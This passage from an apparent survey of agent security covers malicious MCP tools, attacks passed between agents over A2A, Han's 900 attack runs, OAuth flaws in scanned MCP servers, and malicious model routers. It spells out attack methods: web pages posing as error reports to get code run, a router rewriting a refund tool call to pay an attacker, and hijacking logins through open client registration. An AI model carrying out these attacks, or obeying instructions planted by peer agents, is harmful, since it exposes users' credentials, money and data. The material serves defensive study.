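Hu and colleagues tested three scanners made for agent tools, as well as general malware detection and software that looks for dangerous patterns in code. They found that these existing methods missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms. False alarms are a practical problem for a large directory. As an illustration, if a directory had 20,000 tools, 1% of them malicious, and its scanner wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, staff would have to check 3,960 false alarms to find at most 200 malicious tools. Scanners that inspect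 code also can't examine a tool whose owner offers it only as a remote service.

*MalTool* does not give an attack success rate in the usual sense. It shows that the code is easy to write and hard to detect, but it does not measure how often people install such tools or how often agents select them. The researchers made the tools with their own generator, and real attackers may write code that is easier or harder to detect. Still, the result shows that a better model can protect the retailer only partly, because even a model that never follows hidden instructions can select a malicious tool with an innocent description.

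### When the request comes from another agent

In the refund example, the refunds agent receives its tasks from the assistant and has no direct contact with the customer. It therefore matters whether a model is less careful with a request from another agent than with the same request from a person.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested whether models could be made to install malicious software. The request came from a user, from text hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent. In the first version of the paper, 7 of 17 models complied when the request came from the user, 9 when it came from the document, and 14 when it came from another agent. Some models that refused the user carried out the identical request when another agent made it.

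A later version of the paper covers 18 models and reports much higher figures: 17 complied with the user, 15 followed the document and all 18 complied with the other agent. This version gives stronger evidence that agents will obey a malicious peer, but weaker evidence that they trust a peer more than a user, because nearly all of them obeyed the user as well. The size of this difference in trust seems to depend a good deal on how hard the researchers worked on the direct attack.

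*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on whole systems instead of single models. The systems had an orchestrator, agents that read files or web pages, and an agent that could run programs. The user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of a web page. The attacker controlled the page and wrote its text to look like an error report with a suggested fix. The reading agent passed the report on, the orchestrator tried to solve the apparent problem, and the agent that could run programs ran the attacker's code.

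With OpenAI's GPT-4o behind the agents, attacks from web pages led to harmful code running in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded every time. They could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful requests. One agent reported the attacker's text to the orchestrator, which then issued it as an instruction, and no agent had to do anything that looked unusual for its role. This is a confused deputy problem spread across several programs. Researchers have since found a related flaw in agents from ServiceNow, a maker of business software.

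*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an old paper by the standards of the field, showed that a malicious instruction can make each language-model agent copy it into its output, where the next agent reads it. The instruction keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. A later survey, which Han cites, named spread between agents as the least defended of four kinds of threat to agents.

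*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, which sets rules for how agents communicate, and found 11 weaknesses that would allow attacks even if everyone followed the specification exactly. In one, the identity of the original requester gets lost as a task passes through several agents, which lets an attacker collect credentials along the way. In another, an agent advertises unverified skills and so attracts data it should not have.

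Lotfi and colleagues trace much of this to the opacity of remote agents, which prevents the client from checking what they do with the data and credentials they receive. A payment firm's refunds agent, for example, could return a correct answer to the retailer and keep a copy of the customer's details. The analysis covers only the written specification, so it shows which attacks the specification permits but not how often they would work against a particular product.

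Trust can also fail where two protocols meet. In what researchers call protocol pivoting, an attacker gets in through one protocol, such as A2A, and exploits the different assumptions of another, such as MCP, to reach something the first would not have allowed. Working software also shows signs of misplaced trust. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a claim by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server send requests on his behalf. It is a fault in ordinary code, so it is weak evidence of how readily a model believes another agent.

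### Nine hundred attacks over A2A

Han offers one of the more detailed measurements of what happens when a hostile agent contacts another over A2A. The attacker in this experiment is an AI agent with a valid credential, as might happen if a business partner turned malicious or had its key stolen. It can send the target tasks and ask about their progress. It cannot run commands or read files on the target's machine, but the target agent can.

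The attacker tries to persuade the target to install and start a small program. Once the program is running, the attacker communicates with it directly, finds a decoy file and copies it out. None of these later steps pass through the target's model, so its only real chance to stop the attack is when it decides whether to install the program. The first request also looks less suspicious because it leaves out the rest of the plan.

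Han tried three versions of the attack on three agent programs, each combined with five models from Chinese developers, and repeated every combination 20 times. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 20 = 900 runs. Each run ended in one of four ways:

- In 451 runs (50%), the model refused or did only the harmless part of the task.
- In 124 runs (14%), the model began the harmful part and then stopped of its own accord.
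- In 82 runs (9%), the model went along with the attack, but the software around it blocked the result.
- In 243 runs (27%), the attacker obtained the decoy file.

An ordinary attack success rate would give only the 27%. The breakdown shows that the attack worked on the model, at least in part, in half of all runs, and that the surrounding software prevented some losses. It also helps the agent's owner decide whether to look for a better model or for tighter limits on what the agent may install.

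The three agent programs ran the same five models, but their results were far apart.

| Agent program | Model refused | Attack stopped later | Decoy file stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| hermes-agent | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 9% | 45% |

The models refused less often with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, yet the attacker got the file about half as often, because many of the attacks stopped partway. Ranking the two programs by refusals therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by stolen files. Since the models were the same throughout, the software must account for most of the difference, including what it tells the model about the sender. hermes-agent, which had the best result, warns the model that a message from another agent is untrusted.

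The table is not a fair ranking of the products. Claude Code does not come with an A2A server, so Han had to connect it to one, and it ran on other companies' models instead of Anthropic's. The differences between single combinations are also uncertain, because each combination had only 20 runs. If 5 of the 20 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The totals for each program are less uncertain because they are based on 300 runs.

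Two design choices affect the overall figure of 27%, which is therefore neither a typical rate nor a worst case. None of the programs restricted tasks by caller, so any caller with a valid credential could request any task. A retailer that limited its courier's agent to questions about deliveries would stop some of these attacks before they reached a model. On the other hand, Han adjusted the attacks to produce a variety of outcomes, not to make them as effective as possible.

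A follow-up, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), examined how the target agent's memory affects attacks. Some agents keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them when a similar one arrives. The model was more likely to go along with the attack if the notes recorded that such tasks had gone well, and less likely if they recorded failures. This effect was larger than that of any warning label in the study. Most agents with both kinds of note behaved roughly as they did with no notes.

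Memory of this sort could matter a great deal for specialised agents, which do similar jobs every day and mostly succeed. A refunds agent with a long record of success might treat the next request less cautiously than a new agent would. The evidence is thin so far, because the memory experiment covered only four combinations of model, software and label. Han chose some of them because their earlier results were unusually high or low, and such results often move back towards the average by themselves.

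### Capability and resistance

Zou and colleagues compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but the relation was weak, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but substantially different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but its resistance did not improve to match. Newer models were not reliably more resistant either.

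Giving a model more time to reason helped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Claude models were the most resistant in the competition, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability, although the experiment can't separate the two. OpenAI's o3 was added late in the competition, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

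The MCPTox results suggest the opposite. According to *The Model Context Problem*, more capable models were more likely to fall for poisoned tool descriptions because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. This explanation is plausible, since a weak model might overlook a complicated instruction buried in a description or fail to carry it out. But the models that the article names as most vulnerable include several small ones, so the list is poor support for a general rule.

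The two findings can both be true because they come from different kinds of test. In the competition, people wrote attacks against specific agents and improved them with each attempt, so they would soon replace an attack that was too complicated for a weak model with a simpler one. In a fixed set of test cases, a model can pass some cases because it does not understand them. This safety would be of little use to the retailer, because it would disappear once an attacker simplified the wording or the retailer upgraded its model.

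The choice of model can still make a large difference. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han gave five current models the same strong warning about messages from other agents, and the share of attacks that each model failed to refuse ranged from 0% to 62%. An organisation would learn more from testing its intended model inside its own software than from looking up a general capability score.

None of these experiments measured how losses change as agents become more capable, because the scenarios fix the agent's permissions in advance. A real owner might expand those permissions with each new model.

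### Why the rates are hard to carry over to real systems

Laboratory success rates probably overstate the danger in two respects. The simulated workplace leaves out many of the safeguards that would stop an attack in practice. For example, a bank's fraud check or an employee might catch a £900 refund for a kettle. Competition participants also knew exactly what they had to achieve and got immediate feedback on each attempt, while a criminal who sends a delivery note may never learn why it failed.

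These results may understate the risk in other respects. A competition ends after a month, but a criminal who expects to steal far more than the prize money can work for longer. Han used a fixed set of attacks and did not adapt them to the target's defences, although attackers who do adapt have broken most published defences against injection. Han also notes research in which most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent ignored the planted instruction, not because it recognised and refused it. The owner of such an agent has less assurance that it will resist the next attack.

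The same test can give different results at different times. Han compared runs with and without a short line stating that a message had come over A2A. When the comparison used batches from different periods, the line appeared to reduce the rate of successful thefts by 24 percentage points on one agent program and 36 on another. When Han alternated the two conditions within a single day, the reductions were only about 7 and 13 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 30 runs per condition on each program. No developer had announced a new model version in the meantime, so either something had changed unannounced or conditions on the test system had drifted.

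Models also go out of date quickly. Developers have replaced the leading models from the 2025 competition and already plan to retire one of the five that Han tested in 2026. Researchers may soon be unable to repeat an experiment exactly, so they need to run the same method on each new generation of models to learn whether agents are improving.

The largest gap in the work on connected agents is that none of these experiments varied the number of agents while keeping the total set of permissions the same. Lupinacci and colleagues changed who made the request, Triedman and colleagues changed the orchestrator, and Han changed the model and the software around it while keeping one attacker and one target. The experiments show that an attack can pass through a link between agents, often with a high rate of success, but the retailer cannot use them to estimate how much risk a ninth agent would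 add.

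## Scans of the servers that give agents their tools

Researchers scan the internet for MCP servers and check what each one requires from callers, to see how organisations set up real tools for their agents. The results depend partly on the rules that applied when a developer built the server, and the protocol's maintainers have revised those rules four times since MCP launched.

### How the authentication rules changed

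The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authentication rules. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods, and the maintainers said only that they were considering ways to add such rules (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The omission mattered less for servers that ran on the user's own machine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the operating system already keeps programs apart there. Servers on the open internet lack that protection.

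In March 2025 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added authorisation rules for web-based servers, using OAuth 2.1. Authorisation was optional, so a developer could publish a server with no login and still comply. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls OAuth mandatory from this point.

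The June 2025 revision moved logins from the MCP server to a separate authorisation server, which checks users and issues tokens (Parecki, 2025). It also tied each token to one server. Clients must now name the server they want a token for, a requirement introduced to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Suppose the retailer's orders agent also uses a malicious currency converter. If the agent sends the converter a token that the order database would also accept, the converter's owner can use that token to read orders. The database's MCP server can reject a token that names the converter as its only recipient, if it is programmed to check. Authorisation as a whole remained optional in the June version of the Model Context Protocol.

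In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, the Client ID Metadata Document. The previously preferred method was dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself with each authorisation server.

The revision of 28 July 2026 is the largest so far. It removed sessions from the protocol, according to the change notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a server could give each client an identifier at the start of a session and use it to recognise later requests. Now, a server that needs to keep information between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

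The July revision also tightened authorisation. According to Model Context Protocol's release post, a client may no longer reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another, and it must check which authorisation server sent a reply before acting on it. Without this check, a malicious authorisation server can trick an agent that deals with many such servers into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate one. For now the check applies only if the reply names its sender, so the attack is still possible when an older authorisation server omits its name.

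*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the foundation that houses MCP, describes these ideas as established OAuth practice that the maintainers have now spelled out for agents.

### The argument over sessions

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, criticises the removal of sessions, arguing that it moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines that run agents. His main concern is the handle, which is just text in the model's conversation. An attacker who can read that text, or plant some of their own, may be able to use another customer's handle. The resulting request could look like any other to a network monitoring tool.

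Kale also objects to MCP Apps, a feature that lets a server send small web pages for display inside the agent's application. If an attacker stores a malicious script in one of these pages, the script runs when the next person opens the page. The application isolates these pages, which limits the damage.

The maintainers dropped sessions mostly for practical reasons. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it announced the release candidate that a busy service had to send each client back to the same machine every time, or give all its machines a shared record of sessions. Now any machine can answer any request. The maintainers also think handles work better, because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another.

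Kale's title is too strong for servers that use authorisation properly. Since March 2025, the rules have required a client that uses authorisation to send its token with every request, even within a session, so the session identifier was never a substitute for a login. A stolen handle is of little use if the server checks that it belongs to the user named in the token. If the server has no authorisation or skips that check, anyone who presents the handle can access the basket.

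However, one detail in the maintainers' own announcement supports Kale. They removed a function that listed running tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the right client's tasks. Sessions had evidently helped to keep clients apart, and each developer now has to do that by checking identities.

### A scan of 7,973 servers

Zhou and colleagues published their scan in May 2026, two months before the latest revision. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to look for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

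| What a caller needs | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed API key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| An OAuth token | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server in the top row lets anyone who finds its address use its tools. A fixed key keeps strangers out as long as it stays secret, but it gives users no standard way to log in and approve what an agent may do. Zhou and colleagues therefore focused on the OAuth servers, through which agents usually reach people's own accounts.

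The figures count network addresses, not organisations. Zhou and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates, but when they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers closely, they found that 387 of them (35%) were still redundant, for example because one service ran on several machines. If redundancy is more common in some rows of the table than in others, the shares for distinct services could differ noticeably from those shown.

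### How open registration leads to account takeover

Before a client can ask a user for access through OAuth, the authorisation server needs the client's name, to show to the user, and its return address, where it will send the result. A website with a few known partners can enter these details by hand. That is impractical with MCP, because a user may connect almost any client to almost any server. The March 2025 rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which works as follows:

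1. The client sends its name and return address to the authorisation server, which stores them and replies with a client ID.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's login page in the user's browser, using a link that contains the client ID.
3. The user logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code to the return address.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

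The first step is dangerous if the authorisation server accepts any return address from anyone. An attacker can register a client with a familiar name and a return address he controls, then send the login link to one of the retailer's employees. The link opens the genuine login page. If the employee logs in and approves, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. He can then do whatever the token permits without learning the employee's password.

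PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is an OAuth defence against stolen authorisation codes. The client that starts a login creates a one-time secret and must present it to collect the token, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot get the token. PKCE does not help against a falsely registered client, because the attacker started the login and therefore has the secret.

Dynamic registration also causes problems even without an attack. *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol* (Carleton, 2025), a post on the protocol's blog by one of its maintainers, describes databases that grow each time someone connects a new client. An administrator may find hundreds of records for a single application and be unable to tell which are still in use.

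With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is the web address of a file that lists its name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server reads the file during login, so no registration is needed. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, trust would come from the client's web domain. For example, an attacker cannot add their own return address to a file on Anthropic's website.

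He can, however, publish a file on his own website and call his client "Claude". Carleton suggests that authorisation servers restrict which domains they trust or warn users about unfamiliar ones. A malicious program on the user's own machine can still pose as a legitimate one, because a desktop application cannot reliably protect a secret. An authorisation server that fetches files from addresses supplied by strangers is also vulnerable to server-side request forgery unless it blocks requests to its internal network.

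Open registration will remain in use for some time. The July 2026 revision formally deprecated it, meaning it still works but the maintainers intend to remove it in a later version. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) reserves it for older software and special requirements. According to WorkOS, most published guides did not yet reflect this change by September 2026, so developers who follow them may still be building new servers with open registration.

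### Flaws in all 119 servers tested in depth

Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues removed the 387 redundant ones, 32 that turned out to require no login, and 7 that completed a login without any action by the user. They could not test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls. They examined the remaining 119 using their own accounts.

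The researchers' software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one flaw, and the average was 2.7.

| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) | What it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 | An attacker receives the code from a victim's login |
| Server does not enforce PKCE | 81 | A thief can use a code intercepted from a genuine login |
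| Approval page is missing or hides the return address | 72 | The user cannot see where the code will go |
| Server does not properly check the return address at login | 28 | An attacker diverts a code meant for a genuine client |
| Server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | An attacker poses as a familiar application |
| PKCE is missing from the login to a further service | 12 | A code for the further service has weaker protection |
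| Return address is open to tampering during that login | 7 | An attacker diverts the code |
| A code works more than once | 6 | A thief gets new tokens from a used code |
| Protection against forged login requests is weak | 3 | An attacker links a victim's session to a login of his choice |

The rows add up to 335, but Zhou and colleagues report a total of 325. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main result.

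Flaws are also common among ordinary OAuth providers, so finding one in every MCP server is less remarkable than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 out of 100 OAuth providers failed to guard against at least one known threat. Attempts to weaken PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it in that study, and against 68% of the MCP servers. MCP servers therefore seem to have a somewhat worse form of a general problem, and open registration is an additional weakness.

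The tests also give some evidence that an extra link adds security flaws. In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server connected the user to a further service. For example, an MCP server for the note-taking service Notion needs one token from the user's client and another from Notion. Zhou and colleagues found flaws specific to this second login in 18 of the 81 servers (22%). During the second login, one server that managed database projects put the user's return address inside a value that passed through the browser, and did not check afterwards whether anyone had changed the address. An attacker could substitute his own address and receive the victim's login code.

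These percentages do not apply to OAuth servers in general. Zhou and colleagues selected the 119 servers from those that supported dynamic registration, which were fewer than half of the OAuth servers in the scan. They also left out the 316 servers behind company access controls, which are probably better protected than most. If none of those 316 accepted arbitrary return addresses, including them would lower the share with that flaw from 96% (114 of 119) to 26% (114 of 435).

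The researchers confirmed that each flaw existed but tried complete attacks only in controlled environments, without taking over any real accounts. Their reports led to nine entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Seven of the nine concern open registration.

### Testing servers by calling their tools

A login check shows whether a stranger can reach a tool, but not what the tool will then do. Padilla, an independent researcher, tested what tools do by sending them requests. He searched eleven sources, including software registries and public directories of MCP servers, in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. He confirmed 640 different servers and was able to test 414 of them.

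Padilla identified 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, checked them by hand and notified the developers. He had made 19 of them public by the time he wrote the paper. In one, a document-search server inserted the caller's text directly into a database command, as vulnerable websites once did. Another server would fetch any web address a caller supplied, which could include the internal address where a cloud provider issues credentials to its customers' machines.

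The evidence for access to those credentials is indirect. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request for the internal address, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection that eventually fails can also be slow. For ethical reasons, Padilla did not retrieve any credentials, so the test could not establish whether they were accessible.

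Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and reports that none required a login. Anyone who could reach such a tool might be able to take control of the machine behind it. But he identified these tools from their names, descriptions and declared inputs, which do not show whether the commands run in an isolated environment. One server can also offer many such tools, so the number of exposed machines may be much lower than 687.

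His software also flagged 47 servers for poisoned tool descriptions and 38 for weaknesses that let a caller insert commands. He has not measured how often these automatic flags are wrong, so the 68 vulnerabilities he checked himself are firmer evidence.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone on 24 July. He attributes this mainly to temporary installations, such as test systems and developers' laptops. The scans themselves may explain part of it, since the number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July, from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%.

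Attackers have little time to exploit a server that exists for three days, but researchers also have little time to warn its owner, and the same faulty code may reappear at another address. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical (22%) disappeared over those three days, so turnover reduces the risk less than the overall figure suggests.

### Why 91.8% and 40.55% are not comparable

Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, while 40.55% of those in the earlier scan had no authentication at all. A server with a fixed API key counts towards the first figure but not the second, so the two are not directly comparable, but both papers contain enough other detail for a like-for-like comparison.

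| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credential needed | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

Padilla's servers look worse on the first measure and better on the second, but the samples also differ. Padilla did not test servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, which must have excluded many that use OAuth and so raised his 91.8%. Zhou and colleagues counted such servers. Padilla's 22.8% comes only from the 21 July scan, because he did not record the second measure in the others. The two papers therefore cannot show whether authentication improved or got worse between May and July.

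### Reading code instead of contacting servers

Other researchers have studied what developers publish, without scanning running servers. Padilla summarises three such studies. Li and Gao searched for patterns in 67,057 entries from MCP registries. VIPER-MCP traced how outside input moves through the code in 39,884 GitHub repositories. Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers and, according to Zhou and colleagues, found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% of them.

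| Method | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading registry entries (Li and Gao) | Covers the most servers | How a running server behaves, and who may call it |
| Reading code (VIPER-MCP; Hasan and colleagues) | Can find faults that only rare inputs trigger | Private code, and the settings of live copies |
| Checking logins (Zhou and colleagues) | Shows who can get in | Faults in the tools behind the login |
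| Calling tools (Padilla) | Shows what a live tool does | Servers that turn strangers away, and faults that the test inputs do not trigger |

If the retailer published the code of its order server, a code study might find a faulty database query but would not reveal that an engineer had switched off the login on the live copy. A scan would detect the missing login only if the server was reachable from the internet. The registry and code studies examined many more servers than Padilla did, but their counts may include faulty programs that nobody runs and that therefore expose no data.

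### How much harm open servers could do

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one belonged to a customer-management system that its owner had intended for internal use, and anyone who connected to the server could search more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

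Zhou and colleagues do not state how many open servers they inspected, so this case shows that serious exposure happens but not how often. One case in 50 inspected servers would imply about 65 such servers among the 3,233, while one in 500 would imply six or seven. Either estimate would be very uncertain because it depends on a single case. The scans also do not show whether criminals had found the same servers.

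The total number of servers is also uncertain. Kale reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026. Padilla reports that a search of Censys data on 1 May returned about 21,000. The number is very unlikely to have grown that much in a few days, so the two searches probably used different definitions.

Internet scans cannot count the servers inside company networks or those that run as local programs on a user's machine. These probably include many with valuable data, such as the retailer's order and payment systems. Private servers have some protection because an attacker must first get inside the network or manipulate an agent that already has access. But their owners may be less careful about logins because they expect only colleagues to connect, as the owner of the customer-management system presumably did.

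## Measurements of the services between agents and models

An MCP server normally receives only the calls for its own tools. A gateway or router between an agent and its model handles all of the model's input and every response that determines what the agent does next. Ten of the seventeen exchanges in the refund example go to the model, so a dishonest service on that path can collect more information about the retailer than any single tool can.

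### What a router can read and change

Encryption protects each message on its way to the router and from the router to the model provider, but the router itself decrypts the message to choose a provider and convert the format. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that a router can get this access without deception, because customers themselves enter its address in their settings.

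A dishonest router can copy passwords, API keys and customer records from the traffic without changing anything the customer might notice. It can pass requests to a cheaper model than the one ordered, add instructions of its own, or bill for text that nobody sent. It can also edit the model's answers, which is the greatest danger for an agent because an answer can contain a tool call that the agent's software then carries out.

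Routers also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed account of the router study, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a small reseller. The request passes from that reseller to a larger one, then to the routing service OpenRouter, and finally to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the first of these three intermediaries and cannot see the others. As with links between agents, each extra intermediary raises the chance that at least one is dishonest.

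An organisation that runs its own gateway keeps strangers off the path between its agents and the models, but the API keys stored in the gateway make it attractive to attackers. Microsoft (2026) reports that its investigators saw activity against a gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. An attacker who takes over a gateway can do everything a dishonest router can. Attackers gained such access in March 2026 by publishing malicious versions of LiteLLM.

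### One altered refund

Suppose the retailer connects its refunds agent to the model through a cheap third-party router, and its payment system lets the agent name the card that receives the money. The fraud could go as follows:

1. The refunds agent sends the router its instructions, the refund task and its list of tools. The router decrypts the request, reads it and forwards it to the provider.
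2. The model correctly answers with a tool call that returns £40 to the customer's card.
3. The router replaces the customer's card number with an attacker's. It leaves the tool's name, the amount and the format alone.
4. The agent receives a valid tool call over a valid encrypted connection and sends it to the payment system with its own access token.
5. The payment system pays the attacker and confirms the card it used. The agent includes this confirmation in its next request to the model, and the router changes the number back before the model reads it.

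The model then reports a normal refund to the assistant. It never read a malicious instruction, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped. A rule that refunds go only to the original card would have stopped this fraud too, but the agent could not tell that the answer was false.

The encrypted connection proves only that the answer came from the router. Asking the model again does not help much, since the second answer would come through the same router and models often word the same answer differently. The provider may have a record of the model's original answer, but that record belongs to the account of the router or of another reseller further along.

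To detect the change, the agent would need proof from the provider, such as a digital signature, that the answer belongs to the request. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. A signature would not stop a router from copying secrets, which is one reason *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes protected hardware that hides the traffic from the router's operator.

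To test whether agents notice such changes, Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and connected four agent programs to it, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None checked whether an answer had changed on the way, and at least 99.6% of the altered tool calls arrived in a form that the program accepted. A permission prompt could still have stopped some of them from running. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which four coding agents without extra safeguards stopped none of the altered instructions.

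### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do no damage. The agent did ordinary tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and editing files.

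The sandbox carried out every tool call that came back and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and running programs. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as malicious only if it changed a tool call so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package.

They also let the routers see the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. These were canaries, secrets that their owner monitors but never uses, so any use of one shows that somebody copied it.

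| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Router inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Router did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Somebody used an AWS credential that the router had seen | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

In total, nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) altered tool calls. Fu and colleagues count 18 that misused credentials, probably by adding the wallet theft to the 17 AWS cases. The same router may appear in more than one row, so between 18 and 27 routers altered tool calls, misused credentials or did both.

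The figures do not show that paid routers are safer than free ones. One in 28 is a higher rate than 8 in 400, although a single case is too few to conclude that paid routers are worse. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence, because a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers were as likely as free ones to misuse an AWS credential.

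Two of the free routers interfered only under certain conditions. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, so a customer who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other interfered only with sessions in which the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is better read as a minimum for this sample.

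The credential thefts are harder to attribute to a particular router. When somebody used a canary credential, the researchers knew which router had received it, but a thief further along the chain could have copied it. The study would also have missed any thieves who kept credentials for later or recognised the canaries.

### A leaked key and forty decoys

An honest router can also expose its customers if it relies on a stolen key or has weak security. To study stolen keys, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups popular with router operators. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure usage. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials.

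The researchers then set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords, on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of the visitors then used the decoys in their own relay services, and other people's agent traffic began to arrive.

That traffic came to about 2 billion tokens. It included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 different credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent could run commands without asking its user. A malicious operator in the researchers' place could have changed those commands, and the agent could have run them without the user's approval.

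The people behind these sessions may never have heard of the decoys, because they chose only the first service in the chain. The 91% is not an estimate for coding agents in general, because people who send their work through cheap relays may also be less cautious about permissions.

### Twenty relays compared with the official models

In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relays deliver what their customers order. It covered 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the others charged the same or more. An earlier study, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, 2026), had measured consistency, memory, billing and speed at ten gateways. Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays respect limits on tools.

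For each model, the researchers picked 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, then compared the scores. In the first round, 7 of the 10 cheaper relays differed from the official version on at least one of the two models, compared with 2 of the 10 other relays. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so a link with price is plausible but not established.

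Some differences were large. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. The relay may have substituted a weaker model, added instructions or changed settings, but the test does not show which of these happened.

The test can also miss a substitution. When the researchers simulated a relay that secretly sent a quarter of its Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a related, cheaper model, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. The detection rate rose to 78% when half of the requests went to Luna, and to 100% when all of them did.

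The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later with 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Six relays differed from the official models in both rounds, three only in the first and two only in the second. One of those last two charged the official price, but its Astra score in the second round was about 25 percentage points below the official one. Some of its answers said that events from the previous year had not happened yet, which would be expected if some requests had gone to an older model. A single test before signing a contract would therefore have given the retailer false confidence in this relay.

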